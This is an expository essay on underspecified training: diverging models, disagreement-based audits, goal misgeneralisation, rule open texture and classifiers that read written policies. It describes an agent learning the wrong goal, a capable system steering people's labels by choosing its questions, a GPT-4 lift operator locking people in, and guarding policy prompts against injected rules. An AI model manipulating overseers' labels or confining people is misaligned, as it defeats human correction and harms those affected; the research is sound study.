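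*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to networks that predict a number. They trained small networks on the curve x² between −3 and 3. Beyond that range, a ReLU network continues in a straight line. With a slope of about 6 at the edge, it predicts roughly 27 at x = 6, where the true value is 36, and the error grows farther out. A network with GELU units, which are common in transformers, returned about 1,100 at x = 200, where the true value is 40,000. More layers do not help, because they add regions where the data lie and leave the outermost regions unbounded.

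Such a network can also extrapolate perfectly. A ReLU network trained on the absolute value of x, whose graph is two straight lines, continues both lines correctly. From this, Rocha and colleagues derive two conditions for perfect extrapolation. The network must be able to represent the true function exactly, and the training data must include every bend in it. A network trained on three teeth of a fifty-tooth sawtooth function does not produce the other forty-seven. Data that omit some of the bends leave the rest of the curve undetermined, just as a classifier's training can leave the category of an input undetermined.

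### When each account applies

Rocha and colleagues reconcile their result with that of Kang and colleagues by distinguishing the settings in which each holds. Predictions diverge to infinity when the output has no upper limit, the input has few dimensions and the network has no normalisation layers (which keep the features at a standard size). Predictions revert to a constant when the input has many dimensions and either the softmax or normalisation bounds the output.

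Two parts of this explanation are weaker than they look. The softmax keeps probabilities between 0 and 1, but it does not keep them away from 1, and a probability close to 1 on a meaningless input is just what Hein and colleagues proved. Nor does reversion require normalisation layers. Kang and colleagues trained networks with and without them and saw similar trends. That leaves the size of the features as the best guide, and it can differ from one novel input to the next within a single network:

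| Effect of the novelty on the features | Example | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| It weakens all of them | Blurred faces, heavily rotated digits | Close to the training average |
| It recombines familiar ones | Cow on sand | The category of the stronger cue |
| It imitates one of them | Stray pixels that resemble wrinkles | The answer that goes with that cue |
| It enlarges them | Inputs scaled far beyond the training range | Near-certainty about some category |

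Most natural images belong in the first three rows. The last row matters mainly for measurements with no natural upper limit, such as a sum of money or a sensor reading, and for inputs that someone has deliberately searched for. A reward model's score has no upper limit either, but the model's input is text, which has many dimensions, and the language models that produce the score normally contain normalisation layers.

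Someone with access to the network's internals can check which row applies. Feeding zeros into one of the last layers shows the default answer that the biases produce. If a novel input's features are smaller than is usual for training inputs, that default is a good prediction. If they are not, the input contains cues that the network learned to detect in training, and the prediction depends on which cues those are. This check would not flag the cow on sand, because the network learned to detect both cows and sand.

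## Finding the open questions before deployment

Comparing two models can reveal pictures that the training labels did not settle. If both models fit the labels equally well but disagree about a picture, the labels alone did not decide the answer. One model's output does not show this, because a picture of a cow on sand does not shrink the network's features or lower its confidence.

To find open questions before deployment, an auditor can train several models that fit the labels, run them on unlabelled data from the intended use, collect the inputs on which they disagree, and ask a person to label some of those. The new labels show which model to keep or which examples to add to the training set. The first step is the hardest, because models trained in the usual way tend to adopt the same rule.

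### Retraining from different random seeds

The simplest way to get several models is to rerun the same training program with a new random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in their seeds (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020). On the usual ImageNet test, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. They also tested the copies on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual settings and positions. Two copies gave different labels to 50.9% of the ObjectNet pictures, compared with 24.5% of the ImageNet pictures from the same categories.

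Copies of a larger classifier, pretrained on many more images, disagreed with each other less often, but their disagreement rate was still more than twice as high on the ObjectNet pictures (25.3%) as on the comparable ImageNet ones (9.4%). Accuracy on the ordinary test also gave little indication of which copy would do best on altered pictures. When the researchers heavily pixelated the ImageNet photographs, the standard deviation of the ResNet-50 copies' accuracy rose to 2.4 points.

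D'Amour and colleagues found the same effect in a classifier that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They compared how well the probabilities from two copies of the classifier matched the true frequency of disease. The copies did almost equally well on the four types of camera in the training data but differed clearly on a fifth type. A clinic that planned to use the fifth type could have discovered this from its own unlabelled photographs, because the two copies would have given different probabilities for the same photographs.

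Language models vary in this way too. The same researchers pretrained BERT, an early language model, five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to work out which person a pronoun refers to. All 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on the ordinary test. The researchers then gave them sentences in which one candidate was identified by profession and the wording settled the answer. For each profession, they measured how much the pronoun's gender shifted each model's answer. The correlation between these shifts and the share of women in each profession in the United States ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the models, so the seed partly determined how closely a model followed occupational stereotypes.

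When reseeded copies disagree, that is therefore good evidence that training left a question open, but their agreement is much weaker evidence that training settled it. D'Amour and colleagues call reseeding a conservative test that does not explore all the rival models. Simplicity bias, for example, can lead every copy to the same answer on an open question, as when the networks of Shah and colleagues all followed the digits.

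An example from epidemiology by D'Amour and colleagues shows what reseeding measures. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference. A disease with β = 0.5 and D = 5 grows at 0.3 per day, and so does one with β = 0.35 and D = 20. In the standard model, the first infects about 23% of the population at its peak and the second about 58%. The fitted values depend on the starting guess for D, so the spread of forecasts depends on how the modeller draws those guesses. If every guess is close to 5, the forecasts will agree closely, even though the data also fit a far larger epidemic.

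Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, found a similar false agreement among classifiers trained on Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of tissue from several hospitals, labelled tumour or normal. They kept the features of a trained network and retrained only the last layer. Accuracy at new hospitals hardly changed between random seeds. When they forced the last layers to differ from one another, the same features supported rules whose accuracy varied widely, some well above the original model and others below it.

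### Diversify and Disambiguate

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, trained rival classifiers to differ from the start. Their method, DivDis, uses one network with a shared body and several heads, each a separate last stage that gives its own answer. It trains on labelled source data and unlabelled target data from the intended use. In the paper's example, the source data shows cows on grass and camels on sand, and the target data would include some cows on sand and camels on grass.

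The total loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, has three parts:

loss = Σ fit(i) + λ₁ Σ I(i, j) + λ₂ Σ R(i)

The first sum runs over the heads and contains the ordinary classification error on the source labels, so every head must learn to sort the training pictures correctly. The second runs over pairs of heads and penalises the mutual information between their answers on the target data:

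I(i, j) = Σ p(a, b) × ln[p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))]

Here p(a, b) is the share of target pictures to which head i gives label a and head j gives label b, while p(a) and p(b) are the shares for each head separately. The result is zero when one head's answer gives no information about the other's. The third part is a regulariser, a term that discourages unwanted solutions. It compares the share of target pictures that a head assigns to each category with the share the designer expects:

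R(i) = Σ p(a) × ln[p(a) / expected share of a]

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of the last two parts. The effect is easiest to see with target data that contain equal numbers of all four kinds of picture, when the designer expects half to be cows:

| Rules of the two heads | Target pictures on which they disagree | Mutual information | Sum of the regulariser terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground and ground | 0% | 0.69 | 0 |
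| Ground and its exact opposite | 100% | 0.69 | 0 |
| Ground and "always cow" | 50% | 0 | 0.69 |
| Both and either | 50% | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Ground and animal | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The second row shows why Lee and colleagues did not simply reward disagreement. A head that reverses every answer of the ground head disagrees with it completely but still uses only the ground. The mutual information for this pair is the same as for two identical heads. The third row shows why the regulariser is needed. A head that gives every target picture the same label shares no information with any other head, and can still fit the source labels if the network can tell source from target pictures. Only the pair of ground and animal rules avoids both penalties.

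The second stage chooses a head. For each target picture, the program adds up the differences between the heads' outputs. A person labels the few pictures with the largest totals, and the program keeps the head that got the most right. In the cow–camel case, one labelled picture of a cow on sand is enough. Labelling randomly chosen pictures also works, but it takes more labels because the heads agree on many of those pictures. A person can also choose a head without labelling any target pictures, by comparing the heads' saliency maps for a training picture and picking the head that relied on the right part.

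Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on Waterbirds, a benchmark of land birds and waterbirds shown against backgrounds of land or water. They removed every training image in which the bird and background didn't match, so the background predicted the label perfectly. They then measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background that each method handled worst. Two ordinary networks trained separately reached 34.8%, and using labels to choose the better one raised this only to 36.0%. DivDis with two heads reached 82.4%, so the labels were useful only when training had already produced a good head to choose. On Waterbirds and a similarly altered set of celebrity photographs, DivDis did better with four target labels than two other methods of using such labels did with 128.

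DivDis did less well on the unaltered celebrity photographs, where the training set contains some exceptions to the shortcut. It reached 55.0% accuracy on the worst group. The best rival method reached 81.1% with group labels for tuning, but only 40.6% without them. Lee and colleagues designed DivDis for data that several rules fit, and they warn that the heads will not diverge when only one rule achieves a low training error. A few exceptions in the training data can be enough to leave only one such rule, so an auditor who has them should first try a method that gives them more weight.

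### Other ways to make models differ

D-BAT, short for "diversity by disagreement training", trains the models one after another. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train the first in the usual way. The second must fit the same labels and also pays a penalty for agreeing with the first on unlabelled data. For two categories, the penalty on one input is

−ln(p₁ × (1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁) × p₂)

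where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of "cow" from the two models. Suppose the first model gives a cow on sand a 5% probability of being a cow. If the second also gives 5%, the penalty is 2.35. If it gives 95%, the penalty is 0.10. Since the second model must still get cows on grass right, the easiest way to disagree about cows on sand is to use the animal's shape.

In one experiment, the colour of a handwritten digit predicted its label perfectly in training and was random in the test. An ordinary network scored 12.3%, close to chance for ten digits, and the better of two D-BAT models scored 90.2%. Pagliardini and colleagues also prove, for a simplified case with two features, that the second D-BAT model will rely on the feature the first one ignored. The proof requires unlabelled data in which the two features occur in new combinations.

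Teney and colleagues compare the models' sensitivities instead of their answers. A model's input gradient shows how its output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Their method penalises two models whose gradients at the same training picture point in similar or opposite directions. In the linear classifier with features for shape and ground, two models with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) would avoid the penalty, since one responds only to shape and the other only to ground.

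In a large image, many useless solutions satisfy this constraint alone. The researchers tested it on collages of four small pictures, each of which predicted the label by itself. Models trained the ordinary way used a few pixels of the easiest picture and ignored the rest. With the gradient penalty, the models differed, but each relied on one or a few pixels, and even 1,024 models averaged only 71.9% across tests of the four pictures. The researchers then added a second penalty for sensitivity to changes that do not occur in natural images, such as a change in a single pixel. With both penalties, eight models averaged 76.2%, and training each model further on the parts it used most raised the average to 84.8%. Models trained directly on the test conditions reached 85.5%. All these averages use the best model for each test, which assumes that someone can identify it.

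Teney and colleagues object that DivDis and D-BAT learn only two models, which would miss two of the four usable signals in a collage. The objection applies to most of the published results but not to the methods, because both can train more than two models. Lee and colleagues trained 20 DivDis heads on a toy problem, and Pagliardini and colleagues trained sets of five models with D-BAT. An auditor does not know in advance how many rules fit the labels, so it makes sense to keep adding models until new ones stop fitting the training data or stop producing new disagreements.

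All three groups report results on Camelyon17, but the figures cannot be used to rank the methods. DivDis reached 90.4% at new hospitals and D-BAT's better model 93.1%, while Teney and colleagues reached 82.5%. Teney and colleagues retrained only the last stage of a fixed network and started from a baseline of 68.4%, compared with 80.3% for D-BAT. Their method gained about 14 points over its baseline, and D-BAT gained about 13.

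A much simpler procedure can work when the unlabelled pictures fall into clearly separate clusters. A program groups the pictures, finds the groups that contain no training pictures, and shows a person a few examples from each. With cows and camels, this would produce one group of cows on sand and one of camels on grass, and two labels would settle whether to classify by animal or by background. But photographs rarely separate this neatly unless the program already has features that distinguish the animals from the ground.

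### Ambiguous goals in games

The same ambiguity can affect the goal an agent learns. In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and receives a reward for reaching a coin. If every training level has its coin at the far right, an agent earns the same rewards whether its goal is to get the coin or to go right. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when a trained agent stays competent in new levels but pursues the wrong goal of the two.

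In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a method called ACE ("algorithm for concept extrapolation") on this problem. Two of the researchers, including Armstrong, worked at Aligned AI, the company that owns the algorithm. The agent first trained on levels with the coin at the right. It then collected images from 50 levels with the coin in random places, without receiving any reward. From these images ACE produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person chose between them by looking at one typical high-scoring image for each, which supplied one bit of information. The agent then trained briefly on the new kind of level, using the chosen function as its reward.

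| Agent | New levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right, with and without jumps | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both candidate rewards | 65.42% |
| ACE, with one human choice | 71.70% |

The random agent is an important baseline because many coins lie on the way to the right-hand end. The standard agent scored 3.63 points above it, and ACE with a human choice scored 16.20 points above it. Armstrong and colleagues describe this as a more than fourfold improvement, but the share of levels in which the agent collected the coin rose from 59% to 72%. The ACE agent had trained on levels of the new kind and the standard agent had not, so practice may account for some of the difference. The algorithm is proprietary, and its developers ran the test themselves and did not compare it with any other method that searches for rival goals. The result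 shows that one well-chosen question can help an agent, but it does not support the paper's claim to have solved the problem.

The agent that used no human choice tried to satisfy both candidate goals. This is sensible in CoinRun because the character can collect the coin and then continue to the right. But a classifier cannot label the cow on sand both "cow" and "camel", so it cannot compromise in this way.

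Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, used a program to search for levels where rival goals lead to different behaviour. In their example, a mouse looks for cheese that is nearly always in the top-left corner of a maze. Suppose the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of the training levels, and finding it earns a reward of 1. A mouse that always runs to the corner averages 0.99. If training stops once the average reward is within 0.02 of the best possible, it may produce a mouse that always runs to the corner.

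Their remedy is to train the mouse against an adversary, a second program that picks levels to maximise the mouse's regret. Regret is the gap between the best achievable reward and the reward the mouse gets. The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 0 when the cheese is in the corner and 1 when it is elsewhere, so the adversary would show it only mazes with the cheese elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if an agent's worst-case regret is within a small margin of the minimum, its reward will be within that margin of the best possible under any later mix of the same levels. In their experiments, existing training methods of this type misgeneralised less often than standard training, but still did so in some cases.

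The adversary automates the search for disagreements, but the method depends on the reward being correct in the unusual levels the adversary finds. A simulator can check whether the mouse reached the cheese. But if no training signal distinguishes the two goals in those levels, as in the CoinRun test, a person still has to decide which goal is the right one.

### KWIK learning

Unlike these methods, KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning guarantees, under strong assumptions, that the chosen model will be right. Taylor and colleagues describe this framework, which Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh developed. In its simplest form, the learner starts with a finite set H of possible rules and deletes each rule that contradicts a label. It classifies a new input if all the remaining rules agree, and otherwise requests a label.

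With the four rules that fit the cow–camel labels, the procedure runs as follows:

| Picture | Answers of the surviving rules | What the learner does | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | All four: cow | Answers "cow" | Animal, ground, both, either |
| Cow on sand | Animal, either: cow. Ground, both: camel | Requests a label and receives "cow" | Animal, either |
| Camel on grass | Animal: camel. Either: cow | Requests a label and receives "camel" | Animal |
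| Another cow on sand | Animal: cow | Answers "cow" | Animal |

Two requests leave one rule in this example. The learner requests a label only when at least two surviving rules disagree, and whatever the label is, it eliminates at least one of them. If the correct rule is in the set and the labels are right, the correct rule always survives, so the learner makes at most |H| − 1 requests, where |H| is the number of rules at the start. Here the limit is three. Under the same conditions, the learner never misclassifies an input, because it answers only when all the surviving rules, including the correct one, agree.

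The guarantee holds even if later inputs don't resemble earlier ones. Most theories of active learning, in which a program chooses the examples that people label, assume that they do. The drawback is that inputs may arrive in an unhelpful order. In the earlier case where one of ten features decides the category, ten rules fitted the labels, and four well-chosen labels identified the right one. If each new input changes just one feature of a training cow, and that feature is irrelevant, the label eliminates only one rule, and the learner may have to request nine labels.

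A larger set of rules makes the learner safer but less useful. If H contained all 2^1022 rules that fit two labelled kinds out of 1,024, at least two of those rules would disagree about any given unlabelled kind. The learner would request a label for each of the other 1,022 kinds and never generalise. KWIK learning saves labels only if someone has already excluded most of the possible rules.

The guarantee fails if the exclusions leave H without a correct rule. The assumption that H contains one is called realisability. Suppose people intend the labels to name the animal, but H contains only the ground rule and the "both" rule. Each classifies a cow on sand as a camel, so the learner does too, without requesting a label. The rules disagree about a camel on grass, so the learner requests a label, and the answer deletes the ground rule. With one rule left, the learner never requests another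 label and misclassifies every cow on sand. A wrong label can cause the same failure by deleting the correct rule.

Taylor and colleagues discuss a version called agnostic KWIK learning, which handles some cases where no rule in the set is correct but can require too many labels to be practical. Even for linear rules, the number of labels may grow exponentially with the number of features. If it doubled with each feature, twenty features would require about a million labels. In 2016 Taylor and colleagues knew of efficient KWIK algorithms only for simple sets of rules, such as small finite sets and linear rules with few features. They left the extension to neural networks as an open problem.

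DivDis can be seen as a rough substitute that uses a few trained heads in place of the full set of surviving rules. Lee and colleagues guarantee that, in their second stage, the number of labels needed to find the best head depends only on the number of heads and on how far the best is ahead of the second best. They don't guarantee that the best head is good enough.

### Where the audit can fail

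The audit can find an open question only if the unlabelled data contain an example of it. If one cow in ten thousand stands on sand, a thousand unlabelled pictures of cows have about a 10% chance of including one that does, and the auditor would need about 30,000 for a 95% chance. D-BAT's accuracy on pictures of digits stacked above cars or trucks depended heavily on the unlabelled data. Its better model reached 73.3% when the unlabelled pictures came from the test conditions, and 58.0% when they had frogs, cats and other things in place of the vehicles. An ordinary network reached 50.0%.

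Related data can still help a lot. On Camelyon17, D-BAT reached 93.1% accuracy with unlabelled images from the test hospitals and 88.8% with unlabelled images from other hospitals. An auditor can also create the missing cases. Taylor and colleagues mention learners that synthesise an ambiguous image, and research on learners that ask a person for a counterexample to a proposed rule. A farmer, for example, can refute "cows stand on grass" without searching thirty thousand photographs. Asking for counterexamples works only for rules that people can understand well enough to refute.

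Unlabelled data can also introduce a new shortcut. Suppose all the target photographs come from a new camera that leaves a faint mark in one corner. A second model could apply the ground rule to pictures without the mark and reverse it for pictures with the mark. It would fit every training label and disagree with the first model on every target picture without learning anything about animals. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge this failure, which occurs when telling the two datasets apart is easier than learning a different feature. The mutual-information penalty in DivDis discourages an exact reversal, but a head could still use the mark differently. Mixing unlabelled pictures from several cameras makes the shortcut harder to learn, and a saliency map may reveal it.

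Most of the disagreements an auditor collects will be of little interest. Two reseeded copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on 16.0% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, and many of these are presumably difficult pictures that one copy got wrong. To account for these ordinary disagreements, the auditor can compare the disagreement rate on new data with the rate on held-out training data, then look first at the groups of inputs where it rises most. The auditor doesn't have to label every disagreement, because a label that decides between two heads settles all the inputs on which they differ. This is why the DivDis experiments needed so few labels.

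Soares's worry about a system that spends weeks asking about wind and elevation is harder to answer, because a list of disagreements does not show which ones matter. The unlabelled data provide a partial ranking, since a question that affects a tenth of the expected inputs usually deserves attention before one that affects a millionth. That ranking fails for rare inputs on which a mistake would be very serious. Someone who knows the application has to estimate how serious each mistake would be, and no method described here does so automatically.

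An active learner may also pick pictures that have no right answer. DivDis ranks inputs by how strongly the heads disagree, so a half-baked bagel or an aeroplane over grass could rank highest. If the labeller must choose one of the available categories, the choice is arbitrary and may eliminate the better head. The form should therefore include "neither" and "unclear", and the program should ignore those answers when it compares heads. Using several labels also limits the effect of one bad question. Lee and colleagues normally used 16, although one was sometimes enough.

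On Camelyon17, the model that did best at one group of new hospitals was usually not the one that did best at another. Teney and colleagues found that labelling 1% of the images from the intended hospitals, fewer than a thousand images, was enough to rank the models almost exactly as the full set of labels did. An audit therefore has to use labels from each site where the classifier will be used.

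The most serious failure occurs when none of the rival models has learned the intended rule. The heads in DivDis share one body, so they are likely to miss any feature that the body has discarded. Pagliardini and colleagues train separate models partly for this reason, but those can still share an architecture and a training set that favour the same shortcut. If all the rivals make the same mistake on an input, a person who audits only disagreements will never see that input.

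Labelling some of the inputs on which the models agree can expose mistakes they share. If the models are all wrong on 5% of these inputs, labelling 59 of them at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. If they are wrong on one in a thousand, the same chance requires about 3,000 labels. Random checks can therefore rule out common shared mistakes with few labels, but rare ones are likely to be missed unless someone thinks of a case to test.

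## Writing the membership criterion in words

One labelled picture of a cow on sand rules out two of the four rules that fit the cow–camel labels, while the sentence "label the animal and ignore the ground" rules out three and also covers snow, mud and every other kind of ground. Language models can follow instructions in ordinary English, so a developer can now write down a membership criterion instead of having a program infer one from examples. However, several twentieth-century philosophers argued that a written rule often cannot settle cases that its author never thought of.

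### Why definitions run out

Ludwig Wittgenstein argued in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that some ordinary words have no definition. In sections 66 to 71, he looks for something that all games share. Many games have winners and losers, but a child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it neither wins nor loses. Some games need skill and others only luck. Wittgenstein instead finds overlapping similarities, which he calls family resemblances because relatives also resemble each other in different ways, such as build, eye colour or gait.

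A rule that picks one of these similarities will exclude some games. Wittgenstein accepts that people can draw a sharp boundary for a special purpose, but they use the word "game" well without one. He imagines someone who asks a companion to show the children a game. The companion teaches them to gamble with dice, and the speaker objects that he did not mean that sort of game. His objection is reasonable even if he had not thought of dice when he spoke. People who write policies are often in the same position, because their wording can allow cases they would reject but did not think of.

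In his 1945 paper "Verifiability", Friedrich Waismann argued that even precise words have a related problem. A substance might pass every chemical test for gold but give off a new kind of radiation, or an animal might look and behave like a cat but then grow to a gigantic size. Nobody has decided whether "gold" or "cat" would still apply. Waismann calls this open texture and distinguishes it from vagueness. A stricter rule, such as a minimum number of grains, would remove the vagueness of "heap", but no rule can remove open texture because no author can list every possibility in advance.

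The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied this idea to statutes. In a 1958 essay, he imagined a rule forbidding vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly excludes cars, but its wording does not settle whether bicycles, roller skates or toy cars may enter. Hart called the clear cases the core of the rule and the unclear ones its penumbra. Lon Fuller replied the same year that even the core depends on what the rule is for. He asked whether the rule would exclude a working military truck that local patriots wanted to mount on a pedestal as a war memorial.

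Hart still considered rules useful. A park keeper can turn cars away all year without consulting anyone. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he defends leaving the unclear cases open, because someone who fixed the answer for every future vehicle would decide some cases before anyone knew what was at stake. The rule about cows and camels also settles how to label nearly every picture it will be applied to. It does not settle how to label a cama, a cross between a camel and a llama, but pictures of camas will be rare.

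Somebody still has to decide the remaining cases. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes how American law does this. Courts decide individual cases and follow earlier rulings, agencies write detailed regulations, and legislatures amend the text. Courts can also strike down a law that is too vague to guide anyone. Methods for training AI systems on written principles have no comparable safeguards, so in practice the outcome depends on the model that reads the text.

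In an example from He et al., GPT-4 played a lift operator bound by Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. A couple in the lift wanted to go to the lobby during a lockdown for a deadly virus. The model locked them in to keep them safe, then later released them on the grounds that further confinement would do more harm. The law's wording did not determine how to weigh confinement against infection.

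### Concepts that come apart

A designer could point at examples of a category instead of defining it, and build a system that extends the category sensibly. Stuart Armstrong, one of the researchers who tested ACE on CoinRun, has developed this approach with Rebecca Gorman. A definition of "human", for example, would have to work in every future, however strange. Armstrong suggests instead pointing at everyone now alive, adding borderline examples such as brain-dead people, and having the system extrapolate.

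*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) starts from a view that resembles Wittgenstein's: most concepts are bundles of features that usually occur together. It uses death as an example. Before the twentieth century, people could define death as the heart stopping, since permanent unresponsiveness and decay of the brain came with it. A police system trained on that definition would now arrest heart-transplant surgeons, because it would count a patient as dead when the heart stopped during surgery.

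Franklin and colleagues use the term model splintering for a change in conditions that separates such features, so that an old concept no longer applies properly. When the concept defines a reward or a goal, they call the result value splintering. The remedy, concept extrapolation, is to extend the concept to the new conditions while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. In classifier terms, surgery turned a patient with a stopped heart into an underdetermined input, because "stopped heart" and "dead brain" had previously given the same answer in every case.

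The concept of honour has already splintered. The word has covered reputation, a code of conduct, chastity, personal integrity and vengeance. People in a society where these went together could easily feel that it named a single thing. Armstrong asks how badly things would have gone if Homer had programmed an ancient Greek AI system to increase people's honour. Telling Homer to use modern concepts wouldn't solve the problem, because those may splinter too.

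How people divide a splintered concept matters little for some purposes, but it can matter when the concept defines an AI system's goal. *Reward splintering for AI design*, an essay on the same approach, uses the example of people with anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new memories. A psychologist might find it useful to describe their happiness with a separate term. But if an AI system is meant to increase happiness, the separate term excludes these people from its goal, and the system may sacrifice their happiness for other ends.

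The essay also proposes a way to detect when a reward has splintered. Suppose a system talks to people, who afterwards click to record whether they are happy. In training, the people who clicked "happy" also smiled, so rewards for clicks and for smiles both fit. The proposed measure compares how well the system could do on each candidate separately with how well it could do on a weighted mixture:

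divergence = Σ w(i) × best(R(i)) − best(Σ w(i) × R(i))

Here best(R) is the highest expected value of reward R that any behaviour can achieve, and the weights w(i) add up to one. Suppose one behaviour always earns a click and never a smile, a second does the reverse, and a third earns each 70% of the time. With equal weights, the separate maxima average 1. The third behaviour does best on the averaged reward, with a value of 0.7, so the divergence is 0.3. The divergence would be zero if one behaviour could earn both in full, as is roughly the case in CoinRun. It is positive only when no single behaviour can maximise every candidate reward.

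When the divergence is high, the essay suggests that the system either become conservative, for example by maximising something close to the lowest of the rival rewards, or ask people for more labels. Asking works less well as the system grows more capable. If it can predict that one question would lead people to endorse clicks and another would lead them to endorse smiles, it can choose its own reward by choosing the question. People could label some questions as manipulative, but a sufficiently capable system could influence those labels as well. The essay accepts that human advice eventually stops helping, and that the system would then have to extrapolate by its own judgement.

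Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, is cautiously optimistic about generating rival interpretations and detecting conflicts between them, but he finds it much harder to say what a very advanced system should do after detecting a conflict. Someone training an image classifier can print the disputed pictures and look at them. A future system's conflict may be between two internal concepts too complicated to show anyone. Its designers could give it the goal of finding out what people want and let it work out how to ask. Byrnes notes that asking would then no longer be an independent safeguard on that part of the system's motivation, because it would depend on the same motivation.

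Pointing at examples also brings back the original difficulty. Everyone now alive is made of carbon compounds and was born on Earth, but the examples do not show whether either fact is necessary for being human. If "human" is a natural abstraction in Wentworth's sense, capable systems may extend it to new cases as people would, though "honour" is less likely to be such an abstraction.

### A three-clause rule for medical advice

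Text messages avoid Byrnes's difficulty, because anyone can read the disputed message. Suppose the developer of a general chatbot wants to flag medical advice and writes this policy. A message is medical advice if:

1. it recommends starting, stopping or changing a medicine;
2. the recommendation is for a particular person; and
3. the medicine is for an illness or injury.

Here is how the policy applies to four messages that the developer had not considered:

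| Message | Clause 1 | Clause 2 | Clause 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Your eczema is back, so try a hydrocortisone cream." | yes | yes | yes | Medical advice |
| "Hydrocortisone reduces inflammation in the skin." | no | – | – | Not medical advice |
| "Hospitals should stop giving codeine to young children." | yes | no | – | Not medical advice |
| "You get stage fright, so take a beta blocker before the concert." | yes | yes | ? | Undecided |

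The first three results follow from the text and an ordinary grasp of English. The fourth depends on whether stage fright counts as an illness. More facts about the musician might not help, since two people who knew all about her shaking hands and racing heart could still disagree about whether to call her condition an illness.

The developer can amend the policy narrowly or broadly. A narrow amendment adds "Stage fright counts as an illness", which settles how to classify this message and changes no other result. The developer will need another line when somebody asks about nerves before an exam. A broad amendment changes clause 3 to "an illness, injury or symptom". Trembling hands are a symptom, so the message counts as medical advice, as do many messages about exams.

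The broad amendment also changes results that nobody had questioned. "The garlic bread will give you heartburn, so bring an antacid" was outside the policy for most readers, who do not think of occasional heartburn as an illness, but it now counts as medical advice. The new word also has unclear cases, such as tiredness after a long flight.

Earlier labels may now be wrong. If the developer has 10,000 labelled messages and 4% of them recommend a medicine to a particular person for something other than an illness or injury, someone has to recheck 400 messages, which takes three hours and twenty minutes at 30 seconds each. The developer must then retrain any classifier that learned from the old labels, but a classifier that reads the policy each time it judges a message needs only the new text.

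### Classifiers that read a written policy

OpenAI released two models of this kind in October 2025, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that they interpret a developer's policy at inference time, when the model runs, rather than during training. The developer supplies the policy and the content, and the model writes out its reasoning before giving a label.

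*AdaGuard* (2026) describes a similar design in more detail. The policy is a numbered list of rules, and the numbers have no fixed meaning. Rule 3 may prohibit medical advice in one policy and advertising in the next, so the model cannot rely on a memorised list of categories. The policy goes in the trusted part of the prompt, and the conversation goes in a marked region that the model should not take instructions from. Otherwise a user could try to change the rules by writing new ones into the message. The model writes an analysis and then a verdict that lists the violated rules.

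OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an internal test in which a model received several policies at once. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference labels under every policy.

| Model | Inputs with every label correct |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (OpenAI's internal model) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
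| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% |

These percentages understate how often a model applies a single policy correctly. If a model were right 86% of the time on each of five policies, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all five right only 47% of the time. The comparison with the last two rows is more informative. OpenAI made the safeguard models by training the gpt-oss models further to reason from policies, which raised the scores by 11.5 to 13.8 percentage points. A model that already understands the language can therefore still get better at applying a text with practice.

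OpenAI also says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard reasoning directly from a policy. One likely reason is that the labels record how people handled cases the policy leaves unclear. If reviewers have always treated stage fright as an illness, a trained classifier can learn this from their labels even though the policy doesn't mention it.

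The model's written reasoning helps a developer find out why it chose a label, but it is not a reliable record. OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain invented material, including language that does not reflect the policy in the prompt. To find out whether a particular clause decided a case, an auditor should delete or reverse the clause and see whether the label changes.

None of these scores measures how well a model applies a rule unlike any in its training. OpenAI does not say whether the policies in its internal test were new to the models. When judging whether a user-defined policy had been violated, the 4-billion-parameter version of *AdaGuard* was correct in 89.30% of cases on one benchmark and 71.82% on another. That gap of more than 17 points is a good reason not to assume that a model will be as accurate on a new policy.

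Outside researchers have also tested the smaller OpenAI model. *CourtGuard* (2026) gave it safety policies from MLCommons, an industry consortium. These policies are a standard choice, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 classifier follows the same taxonomy. Success under a well-known policy would be weak evidence that the model can apply an unfamiliar one.

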